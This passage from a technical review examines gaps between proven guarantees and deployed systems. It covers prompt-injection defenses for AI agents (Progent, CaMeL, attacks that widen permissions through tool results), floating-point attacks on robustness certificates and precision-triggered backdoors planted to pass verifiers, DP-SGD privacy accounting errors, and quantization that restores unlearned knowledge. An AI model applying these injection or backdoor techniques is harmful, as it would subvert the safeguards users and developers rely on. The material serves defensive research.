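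Such systems have still had little adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated them mostly on static benchmarks, the same method that made the earlier defenses look strong. In their own test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. They used a single hand-written template, so they describe the result as consistent with the case for these defenses rather than proof of it.

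Progent did much worse on ReplanInject. When the user approved every policy change, attacks succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. Ordinary code enforces Progent's permissions, but a language model updates them after reading the results of earlier steps, so an attacker who influences those results can widen the permissions. CaMeL avoids this by fixing the program and the policies before any model reads untrusted text, which is also why it completes so few of these tasks.

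Such a guarantee is also only as good as the rules the system enforces. *Trident* reports that, assuming a careful user, one of 909 attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded with one of the models used. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a certain web page, and the paper's policy let it visit any page without asking. The system kept its guarantee, because the policy allowed every action it took.

These defenses do not cover some kinds of harm. If a user asks how much an invoice is for and an attacker has changed the amount, the agent can report the false figure without taking any forbidden action. Geng and colleagues point out that such an attack amounts to disinformation and found that many existing defenses do not stop it.

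## Robustness certificates proved for exact arithmetic

An attack on an image classifier does not need to contain any instructions. The attacker can change an image so slightly that a person would not notice, yet the classifier gives a different answer. A robustness certificate guarantees that this cannot happen near a particular input x. No input x′ within a distance ε of x changes the answer:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)

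The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 lets an attacker change one pixel by 0.3, or all 784 pixels of a small image by about 0.01 each.

Nobody could test every image within the certified distance, so a certificate needs a proof. Most of these proofs assume that the classifier uses exact arithmetic. Ordinary computers round after almost every step, so the assumption is false in nearly every deployment.

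### Checking the margin

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Its margin over a competing class, m(x), is the difference between the two scores. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Within a distance ε, the margin can therefore fall by at most Lε. The answer cannot change if, for every competing class,

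m(x) > Lε

Suppose a classifier takes two pixel brightnesses, a and b, as input, and its margin for "cat" over "dog" is 3a + 4b − 2. Here L is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the margin is 1.8. With ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the image gets a certificate. With ε = 0.4, the margin can fall by 2.0, so the image gets no certificate. An attacker could then change the label from cat to dog by darkening the pixels to 0.36 and 0.18, which lowers the margin to −0.2.

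For a deep network, the certifier (the program that issues certificates) computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these factors together. The layers rarely all reach their maximum on the same pair of inputs, so the product usually overestimates L. As a result, the check may fail to certify an image whose classification is robust, but in exact arithmetic it never issues a false certificate.

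### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back down to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

| Order of addition | After the first step | Result |
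|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) often splits each list among many parallel threads and combines their results in whatever order they finish. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues showed that this order alone can change a classifier's answer for the same input. The answer changed only for inputs close to the boundary between two classes, sometimes as rarely as once in a thousand identical runs. Once the researchers moved an input far enough from the boundary, no order of addition could change the answer.

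The order also depended on what else the GPU was doing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues could push inputs near the boundary into the class they wanted at least 82.7 percent of the time by running a matrix multiplication of a carefully chosen size alongside the classifier. They point out that another customer's job on a shared cloud GPU might have a similar effect by accident.

### Rounding in the network and in the certifier

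*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presented the first systematic attack on certificates through rounding error. The attack targeted a complete verifier, which is meant to find a counterexample whenever one exists and so leaves no safety margin. Jia and Rinard dimmed test images until the verifier judged them only just robust, then searched near each one for an image that the network classified differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 combinations of image and software. A more conservative verifier failed only on a network they had built to fool it.

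Rounding errors in the certifier's own calculation can also make the certified distance slightly too large, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*. They attacked 45 linear classifiers of handwritten digits and, for the most vulnerable one, found counterexamples within the certified distance for 23.24 percent of unaltered images. However, they had also measured the distance to each counterexample in floating point. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on that distance instead, the highest rate among the classifiers fell to 0.16 percent.

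Subtracting a small safety allowance from the certified distance is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues instead used interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at every step, and reported the lower limit as the certified distance. Their attack then failed on all the random linear classifiers they tested.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, removed rounding from the certifier by using exact fractions. They also gave a machine-checked proof that their code performs the Lipschitz check correctly. They had good reason to do this, because a bug in an earlier certifier let them prepare a digit classifier with a false robustness score of 98.42 percent, even though they could find counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

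On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the verified certifier approved 95.74 percent of test images at ε = 0.3. But the classifier still ran in floating point, and Tobler and colleagues noted that some floating-point issues remained.

### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026), one of the certifier's developers, then tested whether those issues could produce false certificates. The check overestimates L, which might have been enough to absorb the rounding. Murray used the three float32 classifiers from the original study, which recognize MNIST digits, items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and objects in small color photographs (CIFAR-10).

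The first search looked for any counterexample at all. It started from a test image, crossed the boundary into another class, and worked back along the same line until it had one point on each side of the boundary, with a certificate for one point that covered the other. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each classifier. The certificates were false, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard values for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger.

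The second search used ordinary test images and the standard values of ε, and found no counterexamples. It could have missed some, but few or none are likely to exist. Rounding errors can break a certificate only if they exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which Lε overestimates the fall in the margin. In these classifiers, the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the check easily.

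For the third search, Murray assumed an attacker who controls the network's weights. The attacker adds a large constant, such as 1,000,000, to every value in the last hidden layer and adjusts the output layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost completely cancel. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on added constants, so it stays the same.

In floating point, the large constant leaves few digits for the hidden value it is added to. Near 1,000,000, float32 can represent only multiples of 0.0625. If two hidden values are 0.30 and 0.33, adding 1,000,000 turns both into 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting it again gives 0.3125 for both. The output layer then sums more than a hundred such values, which adds more rounding error. In total, the attack made the rounding errors in the network's output about a million times larger.

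| Classifier | Constant added | False certificates found at the standard ε | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed some. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the change. The altered MNIST classifier labeled 98.33 percent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000.

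A larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, but a Lipschitz bound on that change shrinks to zero as the inputs get closer.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its conclusions hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs. The deployed network computes a different function, because its output depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic would not make it practically sound, since it would still be analyzing the exact-arithmetic network instead of the deployed one.

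They demonstrated this with hidden backdoors in an MNIST classifier. A backdoor is a planted behavior that stays inactive until something triggers it. Here the trigger was the precision of the computer's arithmetic rather than the image. One added neuron calculated 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which gives 0 in float32 and 1 in the more precise format float64. When the result was 0, other added neurons shifted every answer to the wrong class. The classifier was right on 98.11 percent of images in float64 and 0.11 percent in float32.

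Other backdoors responded to the order of addition. In the one that was easiest to trigger, the exact sum was 15, but adding the numbers from left to right gave 0. Any result other than 0 made the classifier give wrong answers. These were its accuracies in eight settings, using two software libraries:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
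| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on the GPU, processing ten images at a time instead of one made an almost useless classifier accurate. An engineer might make the same change just to save time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the backdoor in the table but missed the one that depended on the number format, reporting 94 to 97 percent of images as robust, about the same as for the original network. All ten also missed the hardest order-based backdoor, but so few orders trigger it that it did not activate in any of the eight settings. That result supports the theoretical argument but provides little evidence about practical risk. The failure on number format matters more because switching from float64 to float32 is enough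 to activate that backdoor.

Even interval arithmetic can miss errors caused by a different order of addition. If a verifier calculates (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 in float32, every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 16,777,218. A computer that starts with the large number and adds 1 twice gets 16,777,216, which is outside those bounds. To cover every order, the verifier would need to find the ones that give the lowest and highest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally infeasible in general.

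The researchers acknowledge that their backdoors are easy to spot because the weights are so large. They suggest that an attacker could spread the large numbers over several layers, but they did not test this.

### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray repaired the Lipschitz check by keeping the constant for exact arithmetic and calculating a separate limit on the rounding error. The argument starts from the margin that the deployed network reports, m̂(x), and has three steps:

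1. The exact margin at x may be lower than the reported one by up to E₁, the limit on the rounding error at x.
2. Moving from x to a nearby input x′ can reduce the exact margin by up to Lε.
3. The margin that the deployed network reports at x′ may be lower than the exact one by up to E₂, the largest possible rounding error anywhere within ε of x.

The certificate therefore requires

m̂(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

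In the two-pixel example, the margin was 1.8 and Lε was 1.5, leaving 0.3. The image would keep its certificate if each rounding limit were 0.1, but lose it if each were 0.2.

The certifier computes these limits layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the accumulated error by the most the layer can amplify it, then adds the error from the layer's own rounding. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format, which would invalidate the calculation. The limit on each layer's rounding error holds for every order of addition, so the certifier does not need to find the worst one.

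The new check rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches, and it certified nothing on the three altered classifiers. It also rejected some images the old check accepted. The table gives the share of test images that received a certificate. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 before deployment and used measurements from those runs to tighten the limits.

| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
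|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its color photographs contain more numbers, which makes the inputs larger relative to ε and increases the possible rounding error. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST classifier has the same hidden layers and lost only about 1 percentage point.

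These losses are small compared with those of an earlier method. GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for rounding, can certify correct answers for 41.26 percent of CIFAR-10 images if the network's rounding is ignored, but for only 3.00 percent in float32. Murray's method, with measurements, certifies 35.95 percent if rounding is ignored and 27.52 percent in float32. Murray had to modify GPUPoly for this comparison, but chose modifications that favored GPUPoly.

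The repaired check still assumes standard rounding after each operation, which rules out some specialized hardware and some software that merges several operations into one. Even the popular library TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which the standard rules do not allow. Murray worked out how to adjust the limits for this but ran the tests on other software. The proofs are machine-checked, but the certifier is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof of its own.

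Engineers can also try to remove the variation between runs. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that fixing the order of addition makes results repeatable, although two systems that fix different orders may still disagree. A wide enough accumulator, which holds the running total without rounding it, gives the same sum in any order. According to *TAO* (2025), eliminating this variation slows computation considerably and takes substantial engineering work. Repeatable results would still differ from exact ones, so a certificate proved for exact arithmetic would still need a limit on rounding error.

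### When the assumption is load-bearing

Every ordinary deployment violates the assumption of exact arithmetic, which makes it as vulnerable, in Dewar's terms, as an assumption can be. Whether it is also load-bearing depends on how large the rounding errors are compared with the margin by which each certificate holds.

For the unaltered MNIST classifier in float32, more than 99 percent of the original certificates also pass the check that includes rounding, so they hold without the assumption of exact arithmetic. For CIFAR-10, 41 percent pass, or 71 percent when the check uses measurements. The remaining CIFAR-10 certificates are neither proved nor refuted for the deployed network.

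The assumption of exact arithmetic matters more in lower-precision formats. In float16, which keeps only 11 binary digits, Murray found false certificates at values of ε up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32. The repaired check could not certify any images in float16. Low precision is common in language models, where rounding can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

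The assumption of exact arithmetic matters most clearly when someone else supplies the network. A company that trains its own classifier has little reason to worry about constants of 1,000,000 in the last hidden layer. But if it downloads a classifier and relies on a certificate to judge its safety, it could approve a network that the supplier designed to pass the check and fail in use.

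## Privacy guarantees computed for a different way of sampling data

Someone with access to a model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, being in it is enough to reveal a diagnosis. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. But for most models trained with differential privacy, engineers calculate the limit for one way of sampling the training data, and the training software uses another.

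### What epsilon means

Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, and M is a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 1 in 100,000.

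If δ were zero, seeing the result could multiply by at most e^ε an observer's odds that the record was in the data. With ε = 0, the observer would learn nothing about whether the record was included. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an observer who began at even odds could become at most 73 percent sure.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Engineers usually train private neural networks with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step of training goes as follows:

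1. The software picks a batch of records.
2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that record.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no single record has too much influence. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to each number in the total.
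5. It divides by the intended batch size and uses the result to update the model.

A larger σ gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from σ, the number of steps and how the software picks batches. Picking batches at random improves privacy because an observer who does not know which batch contained a record is less likely to notice its effect.

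Most privacy accountants assume Poisson subsampling, in which each record has a fixed chance of entering each batch, independently of every other record and batch. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, so each record appears once per epoch (one pass through the data). Shuffling is faster when the dataset is too large to fit in memory, and it avoids batches of varying size, which some AI chips cannot handle.

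Abadi and colleagues disclosed this mismatch in 2016, writing that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that most implementations still shuffled. It also quoted a 2023 survey in which Ponomareva and colleagues called it "common, though inaccurate" to report the stronger Poisson guarantee for training on shuffled data.

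### Six records in three batches

Suppose a dataset has six records and the software makes three batches. An observer knows five of the records and wants to find out whether the sixth is real or a blank that contributes nothing.

With Poisson subsampling, each of the six records independently has a one-in-three chance of entering each batch, so an observer who learns which batches five of them entered learns nothing about the sixth. With shuffling, each batch has exactly two records, so if four of the known records fill batches 1 and 3, the observer can tell that the sixth is in batch 2.

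The batch totals can also reveal its position. Suppose each known record contributes −1, and the sixth contributes +1 if it is real. With shuffling, these would be the totals before the software adds noise:

| Sixth record | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Blank | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Every batch without the sixth record totals −2, so the remaining batch must contain it. With Poisson subsampling, a total of −1 could come from one known record alone, one known record with the blank, or two known records with the real sixth record.

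Actual training adds noise to the totals, so some of the thousands of batches will look unusual by chance. But shuffling still gives the observer a better idea of where to look. Chua and colleagues calculated this effect for one epoch of 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ at 1 in a million. Poisson subsampling gave an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gave one above 10.99. In terms of odds, the factor rises from about 7 to more than 59,000.

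Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson subsampling when ε is large enough. The Poisson figure therefore sometimes overstates the privacy loss for shuffled data, but an engineer cannot assume that it does.

### Auditing the sampling assumption

Privacy auditing tests whether a training procedure leaks more than its guarantee allows. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, used it to test DP-SGD with shuffling. Their audit is a guessing game:

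1. An observer chooses a target record.
2. A challenger prepares two datasets that differ only in whether they contain the target or a blank.
3. The challenger picks one at random and trains on it.
4. The observer examines the results and guesses which dataset the challenger used.

After many rounds, the auditors calculate how often the observer wrongly reports the target as present (false positives) and how often the observer misses it (false negatives). They take the upper 95 percent confidence limit for each rate and calculate

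measured ε = ln((1 − false negative rate − δ) / false positive rate)

They also calculate it with the two rates swapped and keep the larger result. For example, suppose the limits are 1 percent for false positives and 60 percent for false negatives. The observer then detects at least 40 percent of real targets. If ε were 1, an observer with a false positive rate of 1 percent could detect at most about 2.7 percent of them, so a claim that ε is 1 must be false. The measured ε is ln(40), or about 3.7.

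An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, because a better observer might have guessed correctly more often. An audit can also miss a violation if it uses too few training runs. In one test on CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 runs were enough to reveal a violation of the claimed ε, but 1,000 were not.

Annamalai and colleagues tested three observers. All of them could see the model after every update and choose the target's gradient.

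- The "natural" observer could change no other gradient.
- The "partially informed" observer could also set one gradient in each batch, which helped to show which batch contained the target.
- The "worst-case" observer could set every gradient, which would make the trained model useless.

The table shows what two of the observers measured for a small classifier trained to tell T-shirts from trousers in Fashion MNIST, with a batch size of 100.

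| Claimed ε | Measured, partially informed observer | Measured, worst-case observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| 2.0 | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| 4.0 | 5.78 | 6.43 |

In the first row, the partially informed observer's result raises the factor on the odds from about 2.7 to 32, so an observer who began at even odds could become 97 percent sure instead of 73 percent. With a batch size of 1,000, the same observer measured 0.96 for a claimed 1.0, which gives no evidence of a violation.

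Annamalai and colleagues then examined 101 combinations of settings from two papers, one on image classifiers by De, Berrada and colleagues and one on language models by Li, Tramèr and colleagues. They ran a simplified version of DP-SGD, which adds up plain numbers instead of gradients, with the same noise levels and numbers of batches and epochs, rather than retraining the models. In two-thirds of the settings, the worst-case observer found substantially more leakage than the limit calculated for Poisson sampling. The largest gap was for a language model with a claimed ε of 3.00 and a measured ε of 12.73.

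De and colleagues had openly reported privacy figures computed for Poisson sampling, although they trained on shuffled data. Li, Tramèr and colleagues had not mentioned shuffling, and the auditors discovered it only by reading the code, which used PyTorch's default data loader.

### When the shuffling is incomplete

Some programs shuffle data only within a small buffer, rather than across the whole dataset, to save memory or time. Others form the batches first and then shuffle only their order, so the same records always stay together.

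Annamalai and colleagues audited both variants on a dataset of 10,000 records with a claimed ε of 0.1. The measured ε was 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 records, and 1.00 when the program formed batches before shuffling. With full shuffling it was 0.09.

To see how common the second variant was, they searched public code on GitHub and found it in 290 files, 2.6 percent of those that used either order. The search did not cover buffers, and the code was for ordinary rather than private training. The search shows that programmers write such code, but not how many private models it affects.

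The auditors did not need access to the code that picked the batches, so an outside auditor with enough access to the training run could use this method to check a developer's description of its sampling.

### Small batches and strong observers

One objection to the audit, which Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the measured ε exceeds the claimed ε mainly with small batches and strong observers. With the natural observer, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed value, even at a batch size of 100.

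Batch size matters partly because a record is less likely to enter a given batch when batches are smaller. The Poisson calculation therefore allows less noise for the same ε, and shuffled training relies more heavily on that noise. But the audit is also weaker with large batches, because the other records' gradients interfere with the observer's measurements. Annamalai and colleagues think more rounds might reveal larger gaps.

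The natural observer's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because this observer is suited to Poisson subsampling. When earlier researchers used it to audit DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling, the measured ε came close to the theoretical one. With shuffling, the same observer greatly underestimated the leakage, so an auditor who kept using this established test would have approved the shuffled models.

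Annamalai and colleagues mainly answer that differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so it should hold for every batch size and against every observer. They are right that the reported values of ε were wrong, but their results do not show that an ordinary user of a finished model could identify anyone in its training data.

Keeping the intermediate versions of the model secret does not solve the problem in general. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Annamalai that, for Poisson subsampling, hiding them does not strengthen the guarantee without further assumptions, such as restrictions on the loss function (the measure of the model's errors).

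### Making the sampling match the calculation

The most direct remedy is to use Poisson subsampling in training. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes how to do this with large datasets. Many machines prepare the batches in parallel, so none needs quick access to the whole dataset. The software sets a maximum batch size, drops records from batches that exceed it and pads smaller ones with blank records.

With the same noise, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling. When the researchers instead gave each method the noise it needed for the same small ε, shuffling did worse, even though they used an optimistic estimate of how much noise shuffling needed.

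Dropping records requires a correction to the privacy calculation. If a batch is already full, removing one person's record makes room for another, so the total can change by two gradients instead of one. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) addresses this problem and the Poisson calculation's assumption that nobody learns the size of each batch. That assumption is usually safe when one company trains a model on its own computers, but if thousands of phones send in their contributions, the server can count them. In the six-record example, an observer who knew that a batch of three contained exactly two of the known records would also know that it contained the sixth.

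Feldman and colleagues add a random number of blanks to each batch before anyone can count it. A blank can then take the place of a record removed from a full batch, so the total again changes by only one gradient. In their tests, a well-chosen distribution of blanks increased the privacy loss by less than 1 percent once the average number of blanks equaled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches averaging 1,000 records, that is about 32 blanks.

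Engineers can also replace shuffling with a similar method that is easier to analyze. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning each record to one random batch per epoch, independently of the others. Each record still appears once per epoch, but the positions of the other records no longer reveal which batch it is in. The method is about as easy to implement as shuffling, and in practical settings its privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson subsampling.

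Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, studied a general version in which each record enters a fixed number of randomly chosen batches. Across more than 60 configurations, this version needed up to 9.6 percent less noise than Poisson subsampling for the same guarantee, with the advantage appearing when noise was low. With Poisson subsampling, some records enter more batches than others by chance and so leak more, which fixing the number prevents.

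Calculations for such methods have also become faster. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) lowered the calculated ε in one example from 0.985 to 0.92 without changing the noise, and the calculation took 0.012 seconds.

Ordinary shuffling is harder to analyze. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) proves a guarantee for random assignment and gives a counterexample that shows why its argument does not extend to shuffling. Engineers who still shuffle can safely report the ε for processing the records in a fixed order, because *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* proves that shuffling is never less private than using a fixed order. However, the reported ε would be much higher, about 11.0 instead of 1.96 in the example with 10,000 batches.

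### A minimum amount of noise

Even with correct accounting, DP-SGD needs a certain amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that one epoch of shuffled training with M batches leaks substantially in the worst case unless

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

One record can raise its batch's total by up to 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. Among M batches, the largest noise value averages at most √(2 ln M) standard deviations. If 1/σ exceeds √(2 ln M), the batch with the record tends to stand out, and an observer can detect the record by checking the highest total.

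With 390 batches, the minimum σ is 0.29. With a smaller σ, an observer can achieve false positive and false negative rates that add up to about 56 percent or less, compared with 100 percent for random guessing. The minimum falls slowly as the number of batches grows, and is still 0.17 for 23 million batches.

The same minimum applies to random assignment and Poisson subsampling. With Poisson subsampling, the proven leakage below that minimum is about a third smaller, because a record has a 37 percent chance of entering no batch during the epoch. Switching to a sampling method with a correct proof therefore does not remove the need for noise.

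Ertan and van Dijk measured the effect on accuracy by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs with σ = 0.29 and a batch size of 128. Accuracy fell from 82.2 to 43.4 percent with shuffling, and from 81.8 to 45.7 percent with Poisson subsampling. With a batch size of 512 and slightly more noise, the model trained with shuffling reached 61.9 percent. The researchers chose most of the training settings for a model without noise, so better settings might reduce the drop in accuracy.

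Meeting the minimum noise level does not guarantee good privacy. With 390 shuffled batches and σ = 0.29, ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219.2 after 25. But more noise and enough data can give strong privacy. Van Dijk and Ertan give an example with σ = 1 and 11.4 million records randomly assigned to 1.14 million batches for a single epoch. Any observer's two error rates would then add up to at least 99 percent.

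Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case observer in the definition of privacy, not to DP-SGD. They suggest studying weaker definitions, such as one that requires privacy for most datasets instead of all. Training might then need less noise, but the guarantee would also assume that the actual training data are not among the exceptions.

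## Refusals and unlearning measured at one precision and batch size

Differential privacy protects people's records during training, whereas unlearning means training a finished model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. A developer might use unlearning to honor a person's legal right to have data erased, or to remove copyrighted books or knowledge that would help someone cause harm.

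Developers usually test a model's unlearning and its refusals of harmful requests with its weights in a 16-bit format. Whoever runs the model may then quantize it, storing the weights in fewer bits. Llama 2 7B takes up 13.4 gigabytes in 16 bits and 3.8 in 4 bits, so the 4-bit version runs on much cheaper hardware. The server may also process each request in a batch with other users' requests, even if the developers tested requests one at a time. Both changes alter the model's arithmetic, but quantization has had much larger effects on safety than batching.

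### How rounding can undo unlearning

To quantize a group of weights to N bits, a simple method takes the largest absolute value in the group and calculates a step size:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.23 to 0.22.

| Format | Step size | 0.23 becomes | 0.22 becomes |
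|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.00625 | 0.23125 | 0.21875 |
| 4-bit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can erase the change that unlearning made to a weight. If this happens to nearly all the weights, quantizing the unlearned model produces almost the same model as quantizing the original, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

A weight change smaller than the quantization step Δ can survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, if the step at 4 bits is 0.1, a change from 0.245 to 0.255 moves the rounded weight from 0.2 to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of size d crosses one with probability d/Δ, which is 10 percent for a change of 0.01.

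Unlearning usually makes much smaller changes. Larger ones would damage the model's other abilities, so developers use low learning rates and penalize the model for getting worse on material it should keep. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured an average change of about 0.00003 in a 7-billion-weight model, compared with a 4-bit step of about 0.27. By the formula above, about one weight in 9,000 would round to a different value. This fits their finding that more than 99.9 percent of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

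With an 8-bit step, which is 16 times smaller than a 4-bit step, about one weight in 560 would round differently. That share is still tiny, so the number of changed weights does not fully explain why unlearning often survives at 8 bits. It may survive partly because many quantizers set a separate step for each row or small group of weights, which makes most steps smaller than the one Mishra and Mehreen used.

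### Forgotten novels that return at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the failure at scale in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tested two basic methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the text it must forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer.

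They ran each method alone and with each of two safeguards for the model's other knowledge, making six variants in all. One safeguard continues ordinary training on material the model should keep, such as pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The other penalizes the model if its predictions on that material drift from the original model's.

Models unlearned with a safeguard retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost before quantization, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. These percentages appear to compare each model with the original at the same precision, since quantization alone makes the original reproduce the text less accurately. The table shows how closely each model continued passages from the novels, where 100 is an exact match.

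| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. Quantization did not help a model that had never seen the novels, so the unlearned models must have kept the text in some hidden form.

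The scores on material the models should have kept also support the rounding explanation, because rounding undid the accidental damage along with the intended forgetting. Unlearning with gradient ascent and the drift penalty reduced this score to 33.7. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised it to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5.

GPTQ and AWQ, more advanced quantization methods that use sample text to reduce the harm from rounding, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding on the news articles. Unlearning by gradient ascent without a safeguard remained effective at 4 bits, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the material it should have kept.

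### Unlearning methods designed for quantization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy makes larger changes to the network, but only to the parts most involved in predicting the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the drift penalty, it lowered the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the 4-bit score on material the model was meant to retain from 51.3 to 35.5. Combined with gradient ascent and continued training, it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, even before quantization. They describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

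In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. This allows a higher learning rate with less risk to the model's other abilities. They add the adapter to the original weights before quantizing. With NPO and continued training, 4-bit quantization lowered the score on material the model was meant to retain by 1.6 points, compared with 9.9 points for ordinary unlearning.

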